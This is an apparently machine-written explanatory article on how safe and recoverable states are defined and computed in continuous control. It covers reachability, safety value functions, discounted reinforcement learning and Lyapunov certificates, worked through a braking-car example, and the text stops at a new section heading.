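# Learning which states are safe in continuous control

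## What does it mean for a state to be safe?

Continuous control means steering physical systems, such as cars, robots and aircraft, whose positions and speeds change smoothly and whose commands come from a continuous range. To avoid harm, a controller must know which states it can safely enter. Engineers call these states a safe set. They can derive it by hand for a very simple machine, but for most real machines they compute it numerically from a model or estimate it from recorded data, the behaviour of skilled operators or people's judgements of what is dangerous. This is difficult with any of these methods because a system can be undamaged and still some way from any obstacle when harm has already become unavoidable.

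### States, controls and failure

The *state* of a system is a list of numbers that describes its present condition well enough to predict what it does next. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, gives position, heading and velocity as typical entries for a robot. The *control input* is what the controller commands, for instance an acceleration or a steering rate, and it comes from a limited range because brakes and motors have limits. A *disturbance* is an influence that the controller does not choose, such as a gust of wind or the decision of another driver. The *dynamics* are the rule that turns the present state, control input and disturbance into the motion that follows. With x for the state, u for the control input and w for the disturbance, the rule reads

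dx/dt = f(x, u, w).

Computers act at intervals, so much of the literature uses a step-by-step version, x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), w(k)), where k counts the time steps. A *policy*, or controller, is a rule that assigns a control input to each state. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its policy by trial and error, the control input is usually called an *action*.

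The last ingredient is the *failure set*, the states in which the harm has already happened, such as a collision or a fall. Somebody has to specify it, because the dynamics describe how a robot topples but don't determine whether toppling is bad.

### A car braking towards a wall

Consider a car that drives straight at a wall. Its state is the pair (d, v), where d is the distance to the wall in metres and v is the closing speed in metres per second. The control input u is the deceleration from the brakes, anywhere from 0 up to a limit of a = 5 m/s². The car cannot steer, and the accelerator would only make matters worse, so neither appears in the model. The dynamics are

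dd/dt = −v and dv/dt = −u

until the car stops, after which it stays where it is. The failure set holds every state with d < 0. It is convenient to follow Derajić and subtract a small buffer from the measured distance, so that d = 0 means that no buffer remains, not that the bumper has touched the wall.

Under a constant deceleration u, the car stops after v/u seconds and travels v²/(2u) metres. Full braking therefore gives a stopping distance of v²/(2a). This is the shortest possible distance because, however the driver brakes, the speed after t seconds is at least v − at. At 10 m/s, the car needs two seconds and 10 metres to stop under full braking.

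When the car is 8 metres from the wall at 10 m/s, it has not hit anything, but it can no longer avoid a crash. Even if the driver brakes fully now, the car reaches the wall about 1.1 seconds later at roughly 4.5 m/s, and gentler braking makes the impact harder. The last chance to avoid the crash was 0.2 seconds earlier, at 10 metres, and nothing visible happened at that point.

The car's states fall into three classes. A *failed* state lies in the failure set. A *doomed* state has not failed yet, but no permitted control can avoid failure. From a *recoverable* state, at least one permitted control keeps the car out of the failure set permanently. This car's state is recoverable exactly when d ≥ v²/(2a).

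| Distance d | Speed v | Stopping distance v²/(2a) | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 10 m/s | 10 m | recoverable |
| 8 m | 10 m/s | 10 m | doomed |
| 8 m | 8 m/s | 6.4 m | recoverable |
| 30 m | 20 m/s | 40 m | doomed |
| below 0 m | any | – | failed |

Two of these cars are 8 metres from the wall and only one of them will crash, so distance alone doesn't determine whether a state is safe. Safety also depends on what the car can do. With brakes that manage 7 m/s², the stopping distance at 10 m/s would fall to about 7.1 metres, and the car in the second row would be recoverable. It would also be recoverable if it had room to swerve.

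One successful rescue proves that a state is recoverable, but a failed rescue proves very little, because a better policy might have succeeded. Showing that a state is doomed requires ruling out every permitted control, which takes a line of algebra for the car but is most of the work for a walking robot.

Mathematicians call the recoverable set the *viability kernel*. Roboticists often call doomed states *inevitable collision states*. *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) defines these as states from which every path the aircraft could fly eventually passes through a forbidden state. So a fixed-wing aircraft in a valley is recoverable if it can circle without hitting the slopes, even though it cannot stop.

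When disturbances act on a system, "can avoid failure" can be defined in more than one way. Derajić counts a state as safe only if the controller can avoid failure under every disturbance within stated bounds, including one that reacts instantly to the control input. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) call a state viable if some policy keeps the system out of failure for T time steps with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small tolerated risk. They stop at T steps because they put no bound on the noise, and under unbounded noise no such guarantee can hold forever. The two definitions can classify the same state differently. If a rare gust within the stated bounds would make failure unavoidable, the state is unsafe under the first definition but may still be viable under the second.

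### Conflicting uses of "safe state"

The literature disagrees on whether the car at 8 metres is in a safe state. Eisele and colleagues devote an appendix to the problem and cite one work on each side. *Safe Learning in Robotics*, a review by Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), uses constraints on the state to define the "set of safe operating states", with the lane of a self-driving car as the example. Under this definition a state is safe if the system has not failed, so the car at 8 metres is in a safe state. *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions*, by Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), requires that the system never leave the safe set once it is inside, which rules out the car's state.

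Eisele and colleagues call a state "safe" if it has not failed and "viable" if failure can still be avoided from it. Their examples of safe but unviable states are a robot that has stumbled too far to catch itself but has not yet hit the ground, and a car on a slope whose engine is too weak to climb back up.

The division is slightly less clear than it looks in the appendix. Cheng and colleagues start with an arbitrary set, such as the workspace of a robot arm, and then look for a controller that keeps the system inside it. Whether such a controller exists depends on the dynamics. For the braking car, no controller can keep the car within the set of all states with d ≥ 0 from every starting state, because a car at 8 metres and 10 m/s will leave the set whatever the driver does. A controller can keep the car within the smaller set where d ≥ v²/(2a).

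Newer papers use the term "safe set" in different ways. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) call the states that satisfy the constraint now the "safe set", S, and look for a smaller set inside it that a controller can keep the system in. Derajić uses the same name and letter for the smaller kind of set. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) more carefully calls the larger set the "instantaneous safe set".

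An older scheme defines "safe" more strictly than either usage. *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, 2008) calls a doomed state "supercritical". A recoverable state is "critical" if at least one available action would lead to a doomed state, and "safe" if none would. Suppose the car's controller decides every tenth of a second. At 10.5 metres and 10 m/s the car can still stop, but coasting for one interval uses up a metre and leaves it doomed, so the state is critical. At 13 metres the car can still stop after any single action, so the state is safe.

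Hans and colleagues used a simplified gas turbine as their test case. More fuel gives more power but can also build up a "humming" that damages the machine. The reward is 4f² − ((h − f/5)/5)² for fuel f and humming h, and any step with a reward below −1 counts as fatal. Fuel can change by only 0.05 per step. The humming at the next step is twice the new fuel level times the present humming, but it never falls below a small minimum. At f = 0.9 and h = 4, the reward is high, about 2.7, yet each of the nine possible sequences of two actions ends in a fatal step, even the one that cuts the fuel twice. Hans and colleagues built the simulation to have many states of this kind.

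*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) lists five definitions of safety. It attributes to Hans and colleagues the view that humans must label states as safe or unsafe, but their 2008 paper defines danger by a reward threshold and contains no human labelling of states. Another definition, which the review credits to Moldovan and Abbeel, calls an agent safe if it can reach each state it visits from any other, so that it can undo its errors. A car without a reverse gear that stops just short of a wall would fail this test because it can't back up, even though it has avoided a crash.

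The meaning of "safe" determines what a classifier has to learn. If it means "not failed", a classifier that identifies every state with d < 0 without error has solved the problem. But that classifier is useless to the driver, because it raises the alarm after the crash. The terms failed, doomed and recoverable avoid the ambiguity.

### Who decides what counts as failure?

The failure set is obvious for a wall, but it is a matter of judgement for moving obstacles, since another vehicle can drive into a robot that is standing still. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) therefore defines a robot as safe if no collision can happen for which it is responsible. One version of this, passive safety, requires only that the robot be at rest when a collision occurs, so it may stop right in front of somebody who can no longer avoid it. Passive friendly safety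 also requires the robot to leave others enough room to manoeuvre, so the same robot has different doomed states under the two definitions.

Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, have had a related argument about *safe exploration*, the effort to let a learning agent try new actions without doing damage. Machine-learning researchers usually take the phrase to mean that the agent makes no accidental mistakes. One critic of this definition asked whose accidents it meant. To an engineer outside the system, every unintended failure is an accident, so the definition would cover most of AI safety. For the agent, an accident would be a failure it did not intend. This makes sense only for agents with intentions, and avoiding such failures is then simply competence. The critic preferred to define safe exploration as better exploration across training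 episodes, so that the agent gives up less reward now to gather information for later.

A defender of the usual meaning conceded that it suits powerful future systems badly. He thought it suited current work, such as training a self-driving car without a single collision, where engineers can use what they know to guide the training. He also asked for a case that would count under only one of the two definitions, and the critic had none. Another participant doubted that accidents would stay clearly distinct from everything else. A robot arm that hits a table has had an accident, but its owners would also like it to avoid motions that wear out its joints.

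For controlling physical machines, the outside engineer's view seems hard to avoid, because the failure set comes from outside the controller anyway. Wear is harder to fit into this view, because a failure set has a definite boundary and somebody has to decide how much gradual damage counts as failure.

### Where a safe set comes from, and why it is often learned

A safe set can come from a model of the dynamics or from human judgement. Given a model, the failure set and the limits on control, an engineer can calculate which other states inevitably lead to failure. People can express their judgement by writing rules, labelling situations, demonstrating good behaviour or stepping in when something looks wrong. Most practical systems use both sources, if only because a person chose the failure set used in the calculation.

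The braking car needs no learning, since one formula gives its recoverable set. For larger systems, the first problem is the amount of computation. Standard solvers divide the range of every state variable into a grid. With 100 points per variable, the car needs 10,000 grid points, and a system with six variables needs a trillion. Derajić puts the practical limit at about five or six variables. Each solution also holds for only one arrangement of obstacles, so a robot that discovers its surroundings as it moves would strictly need a new solution after every observation. These limits motivate the idea of solving many cases in advance and training a neural network to reproduce the answers. The network approximates a safety value function, whose sign separates recoverable states from the rest.

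Often the model is missing or wrong. Brunke and colleagues mention a robot carrying a payload of unknown mass, and they split the dynamics into a part that engineers know beforehand and a part to be learned from data. The known part may be inaccurate. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a robot model that ignores friction and the flexing of the robot's parts. Hans and colleagues concluded from their work on industrial plants that engineers can hardly specify in advance a function for judging safety, and that a program has to learn it from data it has already collected.

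In other cases, nobody can write down the failure set in terms of the state. For example, most people would object to a robot carrying a full cup of water over an open laptop, but no simple inequality in joint angles expresses that objection. In *Neuro-Symbolic Predicate Learning for Semantic Safe Robot Control* (2026), people write the safety requirements as symbolic rules, and a neural network learns to recognise the concepts in those rules from raw observations. This recognition can produce both false accepts and false rejects, and the survey *Physical AI* (2026) says that any claim of safety must include both.

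Errors of this kind matter most near the boundary of the recoverable set. Derajić warns that a small error there can flip the sign of a learned safety function and make an unsafe state look safe. For a car approaching a wall at 10 m/s, the true boundary is 10 metres from the wall. A learned boundary at 9.6 metres is off by only 4 per cent, but a car at that distance would be classed as safe and still hit the wall at 2 m/s.

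## From which states can failure still be avoided, and how is that set computed?

For the braking car, one formula separates recoverable states from unrecoverable ones. Few machines have such a formula, so engineers need a definition of the recoverable set that applies to any dynamics, and a procedure for computing it. The standard procedure computes, for each state, the smallest clearance from failure that the system will have from then on under the best possible control.

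### The recoverable set and its complement

Let F be the failure set and x(t) the state at time t. A *control signal* is the whole course of control inputs over time. If no disturbance acts, the recoverable set is

R = {x : starting from x, some control signal keeps x(t) outside F for all t ≥ 0}.

If the definition used "every" instead of "some", the car's set would shrink to the states in which it has already stopped in front of the wall, because a moving car that never brakes will hit it. The name "viability kernel" comes from viability theory, which studies systems that must stay within constraints, in biology and economics as well as engineering. Jean-Pierre Aubin and other mathematicians have developed the theory since 1976.

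*A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games* (Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin, 2005) derives the same set from the mathematics of pursuit and evasion. The controller steers the system away from F, while an opponent chooses the disturbance to steer it towards F. The opponent can represent another aircraft, gusts or errors in the model.

The answer depends on what the opponent knows. Mitchell and colleagues let the opponent react to the control input at the same instant, but not to inputs that the controller has yet to choose. They call such a rule a *nonanticipative strategy*. The backward reachable tube is then

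B = {x : some nonanticipative strategy drives x(t) into F at some t ≥ 0, whatever the control signal},

and R is everything outside B. Real controllers react to the measured state, and a game in which both sides see only the state might describe them better, but it is harder to turn into an equation. The extra knowledge can only help the opponent, so it can make B too large but never too small. It can also be needlessly pessimistic. If engineers treat an unknown but constant mass as a disturbance, the opponent may change the mass from one instant to the next.

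Suppose a slope or a tailwind can cancel up to 1 m/s² of the car's braking. In the worst case it cancels the full 1 m/s² throughout, which leaves 4 m/s² of braking and raises the stopping distance at 10 m/s from 10 to 12.5 metres. A car travelling at 10 m/s with 12 metres left to stop now lies in the tube, although it would stop in time on a calm, level road. Mitchell and colleagues therefore describe the states inside the tube as ones that "may already be doomed".

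### The safety value function

Whether a system fails is a yes-or-no question, which is awkward to compute with. The remedy, as Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, explain, is to ask a question of degree whose answer also settles the original one. Choose a clearance function l(x) that is negative in F and nonnegative elsewhere. The distance to F, with a minus sign inside F, always works, and for the car l = d. The safety value function is

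V(x) = max over policies of [ min over t ≥ 0 of l(x(t)) ].

The inner minimum is the clearance at the worst moment of a trajectory, since one collision is enough for failure. The outer maximum selects the policy that makes this minimum clearance as large as possible. If V(x) ≥ 0, the best policy keeps the clearance from ever dropping below zero, so x is recoverable. If V(x) < 0, the clearance becomes negative at some point under every policy, so x has failed or is doomed. The boundary of the recoverable set is therefore the zero level of V.

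An approaching car loses clearance until it stops, so its worst moment is the end of the trajectory. Full braking gives the shortest stop, and therefore

V(d, v) = d − v²/(2a) for v ≥ 0.

| Distance d | Speed v | Clearance l now | V | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 10 m/s | 12 m | 2 m | recoverable |
| 10 m | 10 m/s | 10 m | 0 m | recoverable, on the boundary |
| 8 m | 10 m/s | 8 m | −2 m | doomed |
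| 8 m | 8 m/s | 8 m | 1.6 m | recoverable |
| 30 m | 20 m/s | 30 m | −10 m | doomed |

A value of −2 means the car is 2 metres short of the distance it needs to stop. When V is negative, the car cannot avoid a collision, and its lowest possible impact speed is √(−2aV), which is about 4.5 m/s in the third row and 10 m/s in the last.

Here d = 0 does not count as failure, so V = 0 is still recoverable. Most papers count zero clearance as failure and therefore require V > 0. *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues, 2026) showed that the 2005 theorem on this point lacks a condition. In the paper's counterexample, an object drifts at constant speed towards an obstacle the size of a single point. The controller can push it sideways with any strength from −1 to 1, while the opponent must push with exactly −1 or 1. The equation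 gives V = 0 on the line that leads to the obstacle, which according to the theorem means failure. But the opponent cannot push with strength zero, so if the controller waits, the opponent's push moves the object off the line, and the controller can then cancel any push back. The theorem holds if the opponent may also choose every strength in between. Hirsch and colleagues do not think that practitioners need to worry about this.

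### Computing the value step by step

In the step-by-step version of the dynamics, the smallest clearance over the whole future is either the clearance now or the smallest clearance from the next step onwards. The controller cannot change the clearance now, so the best it can do is to choose the action that leads to the next state with the highest value. This gives the safety Bellman equation,

V(x) = min{ l(x), max over u of V(x′) }, with next state x′ = f(x, u).

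If a disturbance acts, the second term becomes the maximum over u of the minimum over w of V(x′). The usual equation in reinforcement learning adds up rewards, so a large reward later can make up for a crash. This equation instead keeps the minimum clearance over time, so a drone that flies through a power line gets a negative value even if it comes out the other side.

To solve the equation, a program starts with V₀ = l and applies the right-hand side again and again. For the car, take steps of one second, speeds of 0, 5 and 10 m/s, distances in multiples of 2.5 metres, and two actions, coasting and full braking. Full braking for one second takes the car from 10 to 5 m/s over 7.5 metres, or from 5 m/s to a stop over 2.5 metres. Coasting covers 10 or 5 metres. At 10 metres and 10 m/s, the first step gives

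V₁ = min{10, max(V₀(2.5, 5), V₀(0, 10))} = min{10, max(2.5, 0)} = 2.5.

The second step uses the new values of the same two successors, V₁(2.5, 5) = 0 and V₁(0, 10) = −7.5, and gives V₂ = min{10, 0} = 0.

| State | V₀ | V₁ | V₂ | V₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 m, 5 m/s | 7.5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 7.5 m, 10 m/s | 7.5 | 0 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| 10 m, 10 m/s | 10 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 12.5 m, 10 m/s | 12.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

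After two steps the values agree with the formula, and a third step doesn't change them. Every next state on this grid falls exactly on a grid point, but normally a program has to interpolate. If the grid held only speeds of 0 and 10 m/s, linear interpolation would give a value of d − 5 at 5 m/s, where the true value is d − 2.5. For the car, this underestimate is cautious, but in other systems interpolation can overestimate the value.

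As the time step shrinks, the recursion turns into a partial differential equation, the Hamilton-Jacobi equation that gives *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* its name. For a time horizon that ends at T, it reads

min{ l(x) − V(x, t), ∂V/∂t + max over u of min over w of ∇V · f(x, u, w) } = 0, with V(x, T) = l(x).

Here ∇V lists the slopes of V along the state variables, and its product with f is the rate at which V changes as the system moves. The car's slopes are 1 along d and −v/a along v, so V changes at the rate −v(1 − u/a). Under full braking, that rate is zero and the car's margin stays constant. If the car coasts at 10 m/s, it loses 10 metres of margin per second. Computing V therefore also gives the best action at the boundary.

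### Why grids fail in high dimensions

Going from 100 to 200 points per axis multiplies the size of a six-variable grid by 64, from a trillion points to 6.4 × 10¹³. Storing a four-byte value for each point would then take 256 terabytes. A finer grid also requires shorter time steps. A three-variable grid with 200 points per axis has only 8 million points.

In 2005, Mitchell and colleagues could handle up to three variables interactively and four or five slowly. That limit has barely moved since, although computers are far more powerful. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) presents a solver for graphics processors that takes 9 milliseconds to compute a three-variable tube for two vehicles, one chasing the other. A four-variable problem takes 16 milliseconds with 31 points per axis, but 0.22 seconds with 51, which is too long for a controller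 that acts 30 times a second. A grid of 31 points is coarse, since over 60 metres of road the points lie 2 metres apart. Weekly and Bayen say of their own work that "we only move the constants", and they recommend other methods for problems with more than four variables.

The speed is still useful when conditions change. Engineers used to compute a tube once, in minutes or hours, and store it. If rain then halves the car's braking, the stored boundary at 10 m/s is wrong by 10 metres. A solver fast enough to run inside the control loop can recompute the boundary, if the car can measure the change.

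Another approach splits a system into smaller parts. Bansal and colleagues describe exact decompositions for some aircraft models, including a ten-variable quadrotor, and approximate ones that treat a variable shared between parts as a disturbance. But analyzing the parts separately can miss dangers that arise only from their combination. For example, when two vehicles flee from a third, an analysis of each pair may find an escape for each vehicle, even though escaping the pursuer would make one collide with the other.

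### Neural networks in place of grids

*DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020) solves this three-vehicle problem, which has nine state variables, with a neural network that estimates V from a state and a time. Training doesn't require a supply of correct values. The program draws random states and times, computes the left-hand side of the Hamilton-Jacobi equation from the network's output and slopes, and adjusts the network to bring the result closer to zero. A constant below every possible clearance also satisfies the equation but is useless, so a second training term pushes the network toward V = l at the final time, where the answer is known. Training starts at the final time and works backwards.

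The slopes matter both in the equation and in the choice of action. Networks with the common ReLU units are piecewise linear, so their slopes change abruptly. Bansal and Tomlin therefore used sine functions instead. The squared error on their test problem was about ten times as large with ReLU and two other standard choices.

That test problem was a chase between two vehicles, described by three relative coordinates, and it has a nearly exact solution. After 16 hours of training, the network's tube differed from the reference by 0.43 per cent of the volume. This figure seems to include both safe states marked unsafe and unsafe states marked safe, so it is not a false-safe rate. Weekly and Bayen's solver handles the same kind of problem in milliseconds, so a network makes sense only for problems that grid methods cannot solve.

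When Bansal and Tomlin described the same chase with six variables, training took 17 hours and the accuracy hardly changed. This is weak evidence that the method scales, because the function to be learned was still the three-variable one in other coordinates. The nine-variable problem took 20 hours, and a ten-variable one, with two cars passing a stranded vehicle, took 25. For these two larger problems, simulated manoeuvres came out as predicted, but there was no exact tube for comparison. Bansal and Tomlin do not expect to escape the exponential growth in general, but they suspect that many robots have value functions with a simple hidden structure. They give no guarantee about the network's errors, which later methods try to bound.

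### What discounting changes

DeepReach requires a model of the dynamics, but reinforcement learning can work without one. The program tries an action, observes the next state and moves its estimate of V(x) towards the right-hand side of the safety Bellman equation. On a grid, the recursion starts from V₀ = l, but a neural network starts from arbitrary values, which the recursion may never correct. Suppose all clearances lie between −50 and 50 metres and the first guess is −100 everywhere. Then min{l(x), −100} is −100 at every state, so the estimate never changes and the program classes failure as unavoidable from every state. Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*, identified this problem and proposed discounting, which gives less weight to events further in the future.

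Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, introduced the version that is now common:

V(x) = (1 − γ) l(x) + γ min{ l(x), max over u of V(x′) }.

The discount factor γ is slightly below 1. The formula works as if the episode ended at this step with probability 1 − γ, in which case only the present clearance counts. With this discount, each full update multiplies the gap between any two estimates of V by at most γ, so repeated updates lead to the same answer from any starting estimate. Such an update is called a *contraction*. With γ = 0.99, it takes about 460 updates to shrink an initial error to a hundredth of its size.

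In practice, programs often learn a value Q(x, u) for each pair of state and action, which lets them compare actions without a model of the dynamics. *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (Tabbara, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does this with the same formula. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) reports that Fisac's group used the discounted equation to train controllers for a simulated lunar lander and for an 18-dimensional running robot, which has far too many dimensions to solve on a grid.

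The price is that the answer is no longer the true V. On the one-second grid, the discounted value at 10 m/s is d − (7.5γ + 2.5γ²), so distance that the car covers later counts for less. The boundary moves towards the wall:

| Discount factor γ | Boundary at 10 m/s | Boundary at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8.8 m | 69.7 m |
| 0.99 | 9.9 m | 87.8 m |
| 1 (true value) | 10 m | 90 m |

With γ = 0.9, a car at 75 metres and 30 m/s counts as recoverable, yet it will hit the wall at about 12 m/s. This kind of discounting can only raise V, so even a perfectly trained program classifies some states as recoverable when failure is unavoidable. The error is largest when the failure is furthest ahead. Raising γ towards 1 removes the error but also weakens the contraction that makes learning reliable.

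The horizon in seconds also depends on the step length. Eisele and colleagues interpret 1/(1 − γ) as the expected horizon in steps. For a controller that acts 20 times a second, γ = 0.99 gives a horizon of 100 steps, or five seconds, which is shorter than the six seconds the car needs to stop from 30 m/s.

The earlier scheme of Akametalu and colleagues offers some protection. It subtracts the largest clearance, L, before discounting, and derives two thresholds, one that makes the safe set too large and one that makes it too small. For the car at 10 m/s, with L = 50 metres and the worst moment at most two seconds away, the thresholds place the boundary between about 2 and 12.5 metres if γ is 0.9 per second, and between 9 and 10 metres if γ is 0.99. An engineer can use the cautious threshold, which gives the smaller set, but only with an upper limit on the time until the worst moment, and for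 an unknown system that limit has to be guessed.

*Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the smallest clearance with a cost that accumulates along the trajectory, and proves that the states whose total cost is negative are exactly the tube. However, the paper's learning procedure converges to the solution of a discounted equation.

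### Finite horizons and unbounded noise

R requires safety at all future times, but a computer can calculate only finitely many steps. On the one-second grid, V₁ covers only the next second, so the car at 7.5 metres and 10 m/s counts as safe because it reaches the wall just as that second ends. Lengthening the horizon can lower V but never raise it. For the car, V stops changing once the horizon exceeds the stopping time v/a, which is two seconds at 10 m/s. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) uses the infinite-horizon limit as its reference because it gives the smallest set that a controller has to avoid. From any state outside that set, a controller can stay outside forever. A finite-horizon set doesn't guarantee this, because a controller can avoid failure until the horizon ends and still be in a state from which failure is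 unavoidable.

If the noise is unbounded, the question is pointless over an infinite horizon. Under Gaussian noise, for example, a gust of any size is possible, so while the system stays within a limited region, each step carries at least a probability p of failure, whatever the controller does. The chance of surviving k steps is at most (1 − p)^k, which tends to zero. If p is one in a million and there are 20 steps per second, the chance is at most 93 per cent after an hour and 18 per cent after a day. No state would pass a test that requires any probability above zero of surviving for ever. This is why Eisele and colleagues fix both a number of steps and a tolerated risk. Bounding the disturbance makes infinite-horizon guarantees possible again, but they hold only while the real disturbances stay within the bound.

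Random noise also changes what V should measure. Ganai and colleagues warn that the recursion, applied to a random system, yields an average of worst moments. A car that stops 5 metres short of the wall in 99 runs and would need another 20 metres in the hundredth has an average of 4.75 metres, which looks safe. They recommend replacing the clearance with a simple indicator, 1 in the failure set and 0 elsewhere. The recursion then becomes

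φ(x) = max{ indicator of failure at x, min over policies of the expected φ(x′) },

and φ(x) is the lowest probability of failure that any policy can achieve from x.

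## How does a safe set based on stability differ from one based on recovery?

Finding the recoverable set takes a lot of computation because every permitted control has to be considered. An older approach starts from a controller that an engineer already has, such as one that balances a pole or makes a drone hover. The engineer then finds the states from which this controller brings the system to rest at a chosen point. The resulting set is usually smaller than the recoverable set, but the engineer already has a controller that works from every state in it.

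### Equilibria, regions of attraction and Lyapunov functions

An *equilibrium* is a state x* in which the system stays once it is there, so f(x*, π(x*)) = 0 under the policy π. The *region of attraction* of x* contains every state from which the policy brings the system to x* in the long run. Nobody can follow every trajectory forever to find this region. In 1892 the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov showed how to avoid that. A *Lyapunov function* W gives each state a number that resembles an energy and falls along every trajectory:

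W(x*) = 0, and for every other x, W(x) > 0 and ∇W · f(x, π(x)) < 0.

Most papers write V for this function, but W keeps it apart from the safety value function.

Suppose the driver wants to park 5 metres from the wall. Let p = 5 − d, so that p is 0 at the parking spot and 5 at the wall. The car can now accelerate and reverse, so u ranges from −5 to 5 m/s², and negative values push the car towards the wall. The dynamics are dp/dt = v and dv/dt = −u, and the controller applies

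u = p + 2v.

The car brakes harder the faster it approaches and the further it has passed the spot. An obvious candidate for W is ½p² + ½v², the energy of a mass on a spring. But this energy changes at the rate −2v², which is zero whenever the car stands still, even in the wrong place. A term that mixes position and speed solves the problem:

W = 1.5p² + pv + 0.5v², with dW/dt = −(p² + v²).

W also equals p² + ½(p + v)², so it is positive unless the car is at rest on its spot.

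For a chosen number c, the states with W ≤ c form a *level set* of W. The car can leave this set only if W rises above c, but W is falling on the boundary, so the set is invariant. Inside the set, W keeps falling towards zero, so the car also ends up parked.

A computer can check the decrease of W only within a limited region, and when a controller acts in steps, a single step might carry the system out of that region. To prevent this, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, surround the checked region with a ring wide enough that any step out of the region would land in it, and choose c below the smallest value of W in the ring. A step from inside the level set lowers W, so W stays below c. The new state therefore cannot lie in the ring, where W is above c, and must lie in the checked region.

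### How much the certificate leaves out

The formula for dW/dt holds only if the brakes can deliver whatever the controller commands. Within the level set W ≤ c, the largest command is 3√c, so the brakes' limit of 5 m/s² allows c up to 25/9, or about 2.78. The level set extends at most √c metres past the parking spot, so the wall alone would allow c up to 25.

At the parking spot, W ≤ 25/9 holds only at speeds up to 2.4 m/s, but full braking from there stops the car before the wall at any initial speed up to 7.1 m/s.

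| Distance d | Speed v | W | In the certified set (W ≤ 2.78)? | Safety value V | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 2 m/s | 2 | yes | 4.6 m | recoverable |
| 5 m | 5 m/s | 12.5 | no | 2.5 m | recoverable |
| 5 m | 8 m/s | 32 | no | −1.4 m | doomed |
| 3 m | 0 m/s | 6 | no | 3 m | recoverable |
| 10 m | 0 m/s | 37.5 | no | 10 m | recoverable |

In the last row the car is standing still 10 metres from the wall, and the certificate still does not cover it.

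Most of this gap comes from the proof, because the controller itself does much better than the proof guarantees. If the software caps the braking command at 5 m/s², the controller keeps a car from hitting the wall when it starts at the parking spot at any speed up to 7.1 m/s. At 7 m/s, the car brakes fully until it has almost stopped, comes to rest 10 centimetres from the wall and backs up to its spot. But W rises at the start of this manoeuvre, so it cannot be used to prove that the manoeuvre is safe. A level set is generally only an inner estimate of the region of attraction, so a state outside it may still be safe, whereas a state outside the recoverable set is not.

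### What each kind of set guarantees

If a level set contains no failed states, every state in it is recoverable, because its controller provides the control that the definition requires. But a recoverable state may lie outside the level set, even with the best possible Lyapunov function, because a stability-based set depends on one controller and one equilibrium. If the driver chooses a parking spot 20 metres from the wall, the level set moves with the spot, while the recoverable set stays the same. Zhou, Oguz and colleagues (2020), in *A General Framework to Increase Safety of Learning Algorithms for Dynamical Systems*, define the safe region as a closed invariant part of the region of attraction of one "corrective controller". They point out that a poor choice of this controller leaves a learning program little room to explore.

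This stability-based definition requires the equilibrium to be a safe state, but it doesn't cover obstacles on the way there. That may be enough for a pendulum, where the danger is falling over, but not for a car parking near a wall. Suppose the wall is 1 metre past the parking spot, and the car is 0.8 metres past the spot, moving at 1.2 m/s. Full braking would stop it within 15 centimetres. The controller, however, initially brakes at only 3.2 m/s² and would stop the car 1.1 metres past the spot, so the car hits the wall even though W decreases until the impact. To exclude such cases, the engineer must lower c to 1, which reduces the certified speed at the parking spot to 1.4 m/s.

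*LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) treats stability, regions of attraction, invariant sets and safety as four separate tasks, each with its own conditions. A safety proof must show that no trajectory from the permitted starting states reaches the unsafe ones, but it doesn't have to show that the system settles anywhere.

Many safe motions, such as a car cruising on an empty motorway, a robot walking or the aircraft circling in its valley, never settle at an equilibrium. Engineers can sometimes rewrite the state so that the intended motion becomes an equilibrium. For example, one of Ledesma Martin and Pauli's test systems is a vehicle that follows a circle of 10 metres radius at 2 m/s. Its state consists of its distance from the circle and its heading error, which are both zero when it drives correctly. This works for a motion chosen in advance, but leaving the circle to take another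 safe road still counts as a deviation that the controller has to correct.

In return, stability provides convergence, which recoverability does not. A driver who always brakes at the last possible moment stays within the recoverable set and stops at d = 0, where the car can stay indefinitely with no margin. The parking controller would back it away from the wall. Convergence also undoes the effect of small disturbances, because the controller pulls the system back after each one.

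Under a disturbance that never stops, the system may not reach the equilibrium exactly. If a slope adds 0.5 m/s² to the car's acceleration towards the wall, the controller brings the car to rest half a metre past the spot, where the controller's command balances the slope. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) therefore requires W to fall only outside a small ball around the equilibrium. As long as the ball lies within the level set, the level set stays invariant under every disturbance up to the stated bound. The system then ends up near the equilibrium and stays there.

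### Safety as the ability to return

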